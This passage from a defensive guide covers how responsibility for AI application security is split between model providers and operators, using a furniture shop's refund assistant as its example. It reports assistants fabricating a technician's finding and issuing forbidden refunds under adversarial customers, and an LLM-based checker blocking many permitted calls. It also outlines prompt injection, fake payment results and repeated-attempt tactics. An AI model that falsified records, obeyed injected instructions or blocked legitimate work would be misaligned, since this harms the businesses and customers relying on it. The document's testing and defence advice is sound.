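One part of the amended Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026, comes close to a standard for jailbreak resistance. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

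Most of the possible safeguards listed in the European Union's explanatory text are ones that model providers already use against jailbreaks: refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must account for foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification, and must take reasonable steps to correct working circumventions that people report.

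A provider that neglects its filter takes a legal risk, although the law doesn't require the filter to be perfect. If it ignored a published jailbreak for months, for example, it would find it hard to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

The deployer's duty is narrower. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output doesn't count. But an operator that sells an image application under its own name is normally the system provider. It then needs to know which filters its host runs and add any that are missing.

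### Standards that assign duties by role

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it names a responsible role for most of its provisions. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps the same roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator embeds or runs one in its infrastructure, and a Data Custodian controls the data the model or system uses. In the table, "must" marks a requirement of the standard and "should" marks a recommendation.

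| Problem | Developer | System Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A threat that the Developer can't remove | Must tell System Operators | Must tell end users |
| An assistant with too much access | Must grant only the permissions it needs | Must grant only the permissions it needs |
| Copying or flooding a model through its API | Must put controls on the API, such as rate limits | No separate duty |
| Weaknesses found in testing | Should share the findings | Must test before deployment |
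| A new version of the model | Should test a major update as if it were a new model | Must tell end users before the update |
| An attack discovered afterwards | Should help contain the damage | Must have logged system and user actions |

The first row describes prompt injection well, so the model provider has to pass on a warning that lets the operator plan for failures. The fourth row should be stronger, because sharing test findings is only recommended even though operators need them more than almost anything else on the list.

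The roles don't neatly match the companies involved in a hosted application. The furniture shop created its assistant and runs it, so it is both a Developer and a System Operator, and the duty to warn passes from one Developer to another. Hosting platforms have no role of their own. The UK code says that a company that only sells models, without developing or deploying them, is probably out of scope.

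ETSI can't fine anyone for ignoring the standard. The standard is mainly useful to an operator in purchasing, because a contract that requires compliance turns the recommendations into obligations. It also recommends choosing external providers that follow it.

American guidance is further behind. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for government computer systems, and it plans "overlays" that select and adapt those controls for AI. The planned overlays cover assistants built on language models, single agents, groups of agents, predictive systems and the work of AI developers. NIST hoped to publish a first draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. But its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026 when it was updated in October 2026. The outline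 is for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, so operators of language models have no overlay to apply. The project's new name follows an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### What the providers' contracts leave with the operator

For most operators, the provider's terms of service matter sooner than any of this legislation, because the operator has already agreed to be bound by them.

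Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access and authority to give OpenAI's agent features. The customer must set appropriate limits and review what the agent does, and is responsible for its actions, including purchases made on the customer's behalf. The clause contains no exception for an agent that was following an attacker's instructions. If a hostile email makes the agent buy $500 of gift cards, the customer has to try to recover the money through its bank. These terms cover agents that OpenAI supplies. An operator that builds its own agent on the API has even less reason to expect OpenAI to take responsibility for it.

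OpenAI's general agreement for businesses makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what its application's users do. The version OpenAI agreed for US government buyers in April 2026 has the same clause. If someone steals an operator's API key, the operator therefore has to pay for the thief's usage, at least until it reports the theft.

OpenAI promises to cover some claims against API customers, including claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but an attack can cancel that promise. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to get copyrighted lyrics, and the music publisher sues the operator. OpenAI's promise doesn't apply if the operator or its end user knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing, and a user who needed a jailbreak to get the lyrics probably did know. The promise also doesn't apply if the operator switched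 off or ignored OpenAI's safety features.

Beta features come "as-is", with no promise that the customer's content will be secure. This matters to operators when a new security feature is available only as a preview.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern the use of its API keys. ConductAtlas, which archives and summarises companies' terms, describes two clauses that matter after an attack. According to its *Limitation of Liability Cap*, neither side can recover lost profits or other indirect losses, and total liability can't exceed what the customer paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. According to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*, the customer bears the cost of third-party claims connected with its use of the service, its data or its breaches of policy. OpenAI's terms also exclude indirect losses on both sides, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business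 Terms*.

Suppose the furniture shop spends $40 a day on Anthropic's API, or $14,600 a year. A fault on Anthropic's side then exposes customers' messages, and the shop spends $100,000 on lawyers, notices and compensation. Even if the whole sum counts as a direct loss, the shop can recover at most $14,600, because the cap is based on its API spending, however sensitive the exposed messages are. It gets nothing for the customers who stop buying.

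Such caps are common. ConductAtlas found a comparable clause on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, and notes that courts in different places may enforce them differently. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a small shop usually can't.

Applied to the attacks described earlier, the clauses divide the losses roughly like this:

| Attack | Relevant clause | Who is left with the loss |
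|---|---|---|
| Injection that makes an agent pay or send something | Customer answers for its agents' actions | Operator |
| Stolen API key | Customer answers for activity under its account | Operator |
| A user's jailbreak that harms an outsider | Customer answers for its users and covers outsiders' claims | Operator |
| Data passed to a third-party app connected to ChatGPT | OpenAI isn't responsible for data once the app has it | Operator |
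| Leak between customers on the provider's servers | Cap on liability; no indirect losses | Provider up to the cap, if it is at fault; operator beyond it |

The first two rows are defensible because the operator can limit payments and protect its keys. The last is hard to justify because the operator bears all losses above the cap but can't repair the provider's cache. An operator with very sensitive data should try to negotiate that clause first, or buy insurance against those losses.

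### Answering to the customer

A contract between an operator and a model provider doesn't bind the operator's customers. If the operator's AI assistant harms a customer, that customer can claim against the operator, whatever it has agreed with anyone else.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, is the clearest example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel, as another page of its website explained. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information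 on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer without being attacked, and the tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. But the tribunal reasoned that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a court could ask much the same question about an operator whose chatbot was manipulated by an injection. If hidden text on a supplier's page made the furniture shop's assistant promise a customer a two-year return period, the customer would have done nothing wrong and couldn't have seen the text. The shop's best answer would be evidence of care, such as test results, logs and a rule that return periods come from its own database. A customer who typed the injection himself would have a much weaker claim, since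 he could hardly say that the promise misled him.

Regulators have dealt with at least one leak. In March 2023, the bug in open-source software mentioned earlier exposed some ChatGPT users' names and payment details to other users. South Korea's privacy regulator found that 687 people in the country were affected, and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting the leak late. This wasn't an attack either, and OpenAI was both model provider and operator, so the regulator didn't have to divide responsibility between the two. But deadlines for reporting a leak can apply to an operator whether or not it caused the leak, so its contract should require the host to tell it about leaks quickly.

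### Which faults count as vulnerabilities

Outsiders find many of these weaknesses first. Whether a company repairs them can depend on whether they count as faults under its vulnerability programme, through which it accepts and sometimes pays for reports.

In April 2026, Security Boulevard published a complaint by a security vendor whose researchers had reported flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. The flaws let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false memories in assistants. The vendor says that AI companies "almost universally" replied that this wasn't their problem. By its account, they accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injections, browser weaknesses and user error as "out of scope", often by calling the attacks social engineering. The article names neither the companies nor the flaws, so readers can't check whether the refusals were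 reasonable, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the issue. The reported replies are consistent with the division in the contracts, where the customer answers for most of what happens outside the model.

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of answers, saying they aren't separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. Google gave a similar reason for excluding content problems when it launched a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. It said these problems need long-term work on patterns across many reports, which doesn't suit a scheme that pays individual finders promptly. Jailbreaks fit that description, since blocking one wording leaves many others.

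The argument is much weaker for injections that steal data, because these often also rely on an ordinary bug. EchoLeak, for example, depended on a faulty link filter that Microsoft could repair. Microsoft gave it a standard vulnerability number, and also has a separate severity classification for faults in AI systems. Google's programme covers injections that make an assistant unlock a door or send a user's private data to an attacker. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, for safety problems, that accepts reports of outside text that reliably takes over a user's agent. The word "reliably" could exclude serious attacks, such as a hostile email that seldom works but reaches thousands of inboxes.

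Anthropic differs most on jailbreaks. It has paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that expose failures in specific safeguards, but it has not offered to pay for every prompt that gets a rude answer.

At all four companies, then, a report is most likely to be accepted when it shows harm to someone other than the tester. A report that shows only that the model ignored a system prompt will probably be rejected. An operator that finds an injection in its own application should send the provider the full attack chain, from the hostile text to the stolen record or unwanted payment, and say how often the attack works.

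Operators also need a vulnerability programme, because ETSI requires both Developers and System Operators to publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and a provider that considers an injection out of scope may send the researcher back to the shop. The shop could accept any report in which the assistant reveals another customer's data, calls a tool without permission or puts harmful code on a page, and decline those in which it only writes harmless off-topic text. It also needs a monitored address for reports and someone who can switch off the refund tool the same day.

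## Dividing, testing and running the defence of one application

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant reads customers' emails as well as chat messages, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $50 without an employee's approval. The shop buys the model directly from its provider, so the provider is also the host.

### Who answers for each attack

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wants one accountable party for each component, so it divides responsibility for a single prompt injection among several parties. The shop also needs to know who answers for the result, so the table names the party best placed to limit the shop's loss, even if the other party's control fails. The other party still has to run its own control.

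| Attack | Provider's control | Shop's control | Accountable | Evidence to ask for | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for prohibited content | Refusal training, classifiers | Topic limits, a label for each customer | Provider | Red-team results by subject | New jailbreaks, until the provider blocks them |
| Customer talks the assistant into a refund | Training to put the shop's rules first | Refund rules and limits in code | Shop | Shop's own attack tests | Lies that code can't detect, such as a false claim of damage |
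| Instructions hidden in an email or web page | Training on injected text | Few tools; no payment details taken from outside text | Shop | Provider's success rates for agents, with the number of attempts; shop's own tests | Misleading answers |
| False page among the shop's files | None | Control over who can edit files | Shop | Edit history | Changes by a dishonest employee |
| Theft of customer records or secrets | Training, which helps a little | Records filtered by login; no secrets in the prompt | Shop | Test with two customer accounts | A thief who has a customer's password |
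| Hostile code in an answer | None | Answers shown as plain text | Shop | Test with harmless code | Misleading text |
| Leak through a shared cache | Separate caches | A random code for each customer | Provider | Written cache boundary; two-account test | Undiscovered faults |
| Break-in to the serving software | Updates, access controls | Sending less personal data | Provider | Independent audit, penetration-test summary, incident deadlines | Exposure of whatever the shop sent |
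| Model extraction or distillation | Limits on what the API returns; account monitoring | Keeping keys safe | Provider | None | Provider closes the shop's account by mistake |
| Stolen API key | Spending cap, scanning for leaks | Key storage and replacement | Shop | Proof that the cap stops requests | Loss up to the cap, then an outage |
| Costly requests | Limit on output length | Quotas per customer, limits on steps | Shop | Cost per customer | Slower service |

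Wherever the table names the shop, the shop should add the name of the one employee responsible. The provider shouldn't train its models less against injections just because the shop is accountable for them. The shop can compare the injection success rates the provider publishes for successive models and move to a competitor if they get worse.

### What the attacks would cost

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 messages a month, 0.1% of them are hostile, and 1% of the hostile ones succeed:

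200,000 × 0.1% × 1% = 2 successful attacks a month.

If the assistant can refund at most $50 on its own, the two successful attacks cost at most $100. With a $2,000 cap, enough to refund a sofa, they could cost $4,000. To keep the expected loss at $100 with the higher cap, the provider would have to improve the model enough to cut the attack success rate from 1% to 0.025%.

This calculation assumes many attackers who each try once, but one person with a script can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. That takes 100 attempts on average at a 1% success rate and 1,000 at 0.1%. At ten messages a minute, 1,000 attempts take under two hours, so the better model only delays this attacker.

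Now suppose the shop allows each account five refund requests a month and passes any further requests to an employee. The table shows the result for an attacker who is willing to make 1,000 independent attempts from one account.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one refund | Average loss at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | Almost 100% | $500 |
| 0.1% | No limit | 63% | $50 |
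| 1% | 5 | 5% | $2.50 |

The shop loses a twentieth as much with the weaker model and a limit as with the stronger model and no limit. It should also limit how many refunds each account can receive automatically, perhaps to one a month. Otherwise, an attacker who finds wording that works every time could collect $250 from five requests.

Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. Two hundred accounts with five attempts each bring the average loss back to $500. The shop can make this expensive by refunding only paid orders, and only to the card used to pay, so each account needs a real purchase. It can also stop all automatic refunds for the day once they reach, say, twice the usual total.

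Email needs extra care because anyone can forge a sender's address. If the shop counts requests by address, an attacker can invent a new address each time. A customer who asks for a refund by email should therefore have to log in and confirm the request.

### Testing the whole application

The shop can't learn from a provider's system card how often attacks on its own application would succeed, so it needs to attack a copy of the whole application, with the same model, prompt, tools and limits but with invented customers and no real payments. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested customer-service agents through conversation alone, without tools. A conversation-only test can show that a model agrees to an undeserved refund, but not whether the shop's software would pay it.

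*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the shop's case. Its simulated retailer has 33 tools, a customer database and a written policy for the assistant. In each of 17 scenarios, a second model plays a customer who wants something that the policy forbids, such as a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address. This customer can't see the policy or the tools but changes tactics when the assistant refuses. Software then compares the database with the state it should be in, so the test catches a payment even if the assistant's last message was a refusal.

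The six models tested failed between 28% and 48% of the time. On average, the retailer lost no money directly in more than half of these failures, because the assistant had only failed to complete a permitted alternative, such as a refund to an existing gift card. The assistants took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3% of the conversations on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 6.0%. If each of the shop's 200 hostile messages came from a sender as persistent as these simulated customers, a 6% success rate would mean 12 bad refunds a month instead of two.

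One of the conversations is about a damaged sofa. The assistant explained that a technician's inspection and other steps were required before it could send a replacement without collecting the old sofa. The customer answered as though these steps were complete. The assistant then shipped a new sofa and recorded a technician's finding, although no technician had visited.

Attackers in the shop's tests should prepare and adapt. The average failure rate was 39.3% when the simulated customer had prepared tactics, but 20.5% when it had only the same goal and facts. In an older CAISI test, attacks developed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate against that model from 11% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for published defences. The shop's testers should also try beginning with an honest request. When the simulated customer first completed an unrelated, permitted task, the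 average failure rate rose to 56.3%. The researchers also tried sending the policy again before the attack on two models. The failure rate fell from 50.9% to 46.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but rose from 49.8% to 56.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues assume that the assistant's tools return trustworthy information. The shop therefore has to add tests in which an attachment or a supplier's page contains hidden instructions.

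Before testing begins, the shop should decide how many attempts to make. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the shop allows five refund requests per account, it can make five attempts from each test account and then separately try to get round the limit. It should also report results for each kind of attack separately. In the simulated shop, the assistants failed the gift-card refund scenario 91% of the time, but never failed when a customer tried to return a final-sale item.

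An assistant that refuses everyone would resist every attack, so a test should pair each attack with a matching honest request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used such pairs to compare two ways of checking tool calls before they run, one using ordinary code and the other using a language model that read the policy and the conversation.

| Result | No checks | Checks in code | Checks by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
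| Attacks that led to a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Honest conversations in which the check blocked a call | None | 2.6% | 24.7% |

In honest conversations, the code blocked only calls that the customer's task didn't authorise. The model often blocked permitted calls, and failed honest conversations rose from 91 to 174 out of 1,242. Code is therefore the better first choice for the shop, but it can still miss a violation visible only in the conversation, such as some password resets sent to an address already on file.

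A language model can play the attacker, but it may refuse. In eight of the main tests, the attacking model's provider blocked it from playing a fraudster, and the researchers excluded these tests from the results. When they reran them with a different attacking model, the assistants failed all eight. A shop that ignores refused tests may therefore overestimate its security.

### When the model changes

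The shop should repeat its tests whenever it changes the prompt, the tools or the model. The provider may also change the service without changing the model's name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests.

They propose that operators write down what an application needs, test each kind of risk separately and block any update that falls short. The shop might require that no test produces an automatic refund above $50, that its software can read every tool call, and that the assistant completes at least 98% of honest refunds. Separate tests matter because an average can hide a serious fault. In a small trial with 25 coding prompts and seven Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, while structured output changed more. A format change could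 stop the shop's refunds even if the new model resisted attacks better.

The shop can refuse a new version until it passes its tests, but it can't block a change the provider has already made under the same name. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using fixed model versions where available and a few test cases chosen to reveal changes in behaviour. The shop could run 20 such cases every morning and keep a second, tested model ready. It should also log which model answered each request, because a classifier may pass some requests to an older model.

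Small differences between test runs can be due to chance. Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran 90 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol three times and found an average failure rate of 34.8%. They estimated that the rate in a fourth run could fall between 26.4% and 43.2%. If the shop's failure rate rose from 35% to 40% after an update, it would need several more runs before attributing the increase to the new model. But a single automatic refund above $50 is enough to show that the cap in the shop's code doesn't work.

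### What the provider's results can replace

Published results can help the shop choose a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, but far more often against some than others, and the more capable models weren't always more resistant. Attacks that worked on more resistant models were also likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If the shop chooses a less resistant model to save money, it should test that model with attacks that worked on more resistant ones.

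The shop can also rely on the provider's results for tests it shouldn't run itself, such as jailbreaks for weapons instructions. But those results can't show whether the shop's refund software checks the order or whether its search tool returns another customer's complaint.

Providers' usage policies may forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards without permission, so the shop should read the current policy before testing. The shop can easily justify trying to get an undeserved refund from its own test copy, because it requests nothing prohibited and affects no real customer, but the test could still trigger the provider's misuse monitoring. The shop should therefore test from a separate account, tell the provider beforehand and get written permission for anything the policy leaves unclear. It should attack the provider's own servers only under a bug bounty that allows it.

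### When an attack succeeds

Suppose the assistant pays 60 refunds of $50 on a Saturday night, when it normally pays five. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests halting an agent within about ten seconds of a safety violation, on an incident commander's authority. Nobody can read an alert and decide that quickly, so the shop's software has to stop the refunds by itself. Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend such automatic "circuit breakers" in their guidance, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

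CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers what people should do next. In its sample plan, an AI engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and both can consult the legal team. A small shop may have only one person on call, who needs the authority to turn off refunds without first finding a lawyer. That person could work in this order:

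1. Confirm that the refund tool is off. The assistant can go on answering questions.
2. Copy the messages, the documents that the assistant read and its tool calls.
3. Find how the attack arrived, and close that route.
4. Check whether the attacker also obtained customer data or a key.
5. Replay the attack on the test copy after the repair.
6. Restore refunds with an employee's approval at first, and automatically once they look normal.

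CoSAI recommends copying the evidence before containing an attack, but the assistant could pay more refunds while the shop does this. The shop can turn off the refund tool first, because that destroys no evidence. It should then copy everything before it deletes a hostile email or clears the assistant's memory.

The third step depends on the route the injection took. CoSAI's sample procedure suspends the session if a user typed the injection, filters or removes a retrieved document that contained it, and takes the agent offline if someone altered the agent's instructions. When customer data may be leaking, the shop needs the stronger response that Help Net Security describes, which is to revoke credentials, block outgoing connections, disable tools and restrict data all at once. This response is too disruptive for a few bad refunds because it would also shut down most of the customer service.

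The provider can help with some incidents but not others:

| Incident | Who is likely to notice | Who can stop it | Shop's records | Provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refunds | Shop, from its refund total | Shop, by turning off the tool | Messages, documents read, tool calls, logins, payments | Prompts and answers, if it keeps them |
| Customer data in an answer | Customer or shop | Shop, by turning off the lookup | The same, plus the records retrieved | Prompts and answers, if it keeps them |
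| Stolen API key | Either, from unusual use | Either, by cancelling the key | Genuine requests; who could read the key | Times, volumes and network addresses |
| Leak between the provider's customers | Provider or an outside researcher | Provider; the shop can stop sending data | What it sent, and when | Server and cache logs |

The shop shouldn't depend on the provider's copy of a conversation, which may not exist. The shop already records documents, tool calls and logins. CoSAI recommends also logging the full prompt and answer and the model version, with an identifier that links all these records. Investigators need the original answer because the model may write a different one when they repeat the prompt. These logs contain personal data, so the shop has to restrict access to them and decide when to delete them.

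If someone used the model or a key in the attack, the shop should quickly send the provider the times and request identifiers, before the provider deletes its records. It should also tell its payment company about fraudulent refunds. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, usually gives the shop 72 hours from discovering a leak of personal data to tell the regulator, and sometimes requires it to tell the affected customers too. CoSAI says that every US state has its own notification law and that other rules apply to banks and critical infrastructure, so the shop needs a lawyer's advice on deadlines before an incident. CoSAI also recommends that contracts with model and cloud companies define each party's role in an incident. The shop's contract should name someone who answers at weekends.

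CoSAI recommends reviewing an incident within one or two weeks of resolving it and holding practice exercises every quarter. One exercise could be to turn off the refund tool on a Saturday night and time how long it takes.

Official US guidance is still in preparation. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlines plans at NIST for separate guidance on attacks against AI and on harm from its misuse or malfunction. The shop may not know at first whether it is dealing with an attack or a malfunction, since a model that misreads the returns policy could also pay 60 wrong refunds. Its first steps should be the same in either case.

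### If the shop runs downloaded weights

If the shop instead runs an open-weight model on rented machines, it takes over the serving software, the guardrails and the monitoring, and several rows of the first table change:

| Attack | Accountable now | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Shop | It has to choose, run and update its own classifiers |
| Leak through a shared cache | Shop | Other companies no longer share the cache, but the shop's customers do |
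| Break-in to the serving software | Shop | It has to install updates and close internal ports |
| Model extraction or distillation | Nobody needs to be | The weights are already public, unless the shop has fine-tuned them on private data |
| Stolen API key | Shop | A thief would look for the cloud account's credentials, which may open far more than the model |
| Costly requests | Shop | Attacks fill the shop's own machines and slow every customer's answers |

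The rows on refunds, customer records, files and hostile output keep the same owner, because those defences were already in the shop's software. The shop can still ask the model's developer for test results and a list of software components, but it has to produce its own evidence about the running service. After an incident, the shop has no provider logs to request.

The model may also be easier to manipulate. In the tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, three open-weight models called a forbidden tool in 21% to 23% of attacks, compared with 6% to 13% for three closed models. Six models are too few to show that open weights are always weaker, but the shop should repeat its attack tests before switching. Once it has switched, nobody can change the weights without its knowledge, but when a new kind of injection spreads, the shop has to install a newer release or retrain the model itself.

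### Common failures and how they show

One common mistake is to let a tool act on information in the conversation without checking it. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an invented travel assistant that issues a ticket only after a successful payment. The attacker learns this by asking about the booking process, then inserts a fake payment result into the conversation, and the assistant books the flight with a false transaction number. The attack fails if the booking tool looks the number up in the payment records. Amit works for Akamai, which sells security products, and an invented case can't show how common the mistake is. But the assistant that recorded a technician's visit to a damaged sofa made much the same mistake.

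The shop can look for this and other failures in its logs and complaints:

| Failure | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rules exist only in the system prompt | Some refunds break the written policy | Put the rules in the refund software |
| A tool trusts the conversation | The log mentions a payment or inspection that appears in no other record | Make each tool check the original record |
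| The assistant makes offers that the shop can't honour | Customers complain with screenshots, as when a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 | Take prices and promises from the database |
| Limits count email addresses | Many small refunds go to new addresses | Count paid orders and payment cards |
| The provider has changed the model | Tool calls become unreadable, or refusals suddenly rise | Switch to the tested second model and rerun the tests |
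| A check is too strict | Employees receive more honest requests that the assistant should have completed | Compare blocked calls with the policy |
| Alerts don't reflect normal use | Staff ignore them because most are false | Collect at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning them, as Help Net Security advises, and keep the fixed limits on meanwhile |
| Nobody on call can turn off the tool | Refunds continue long after the first alert | Give the person on call access, and practise |
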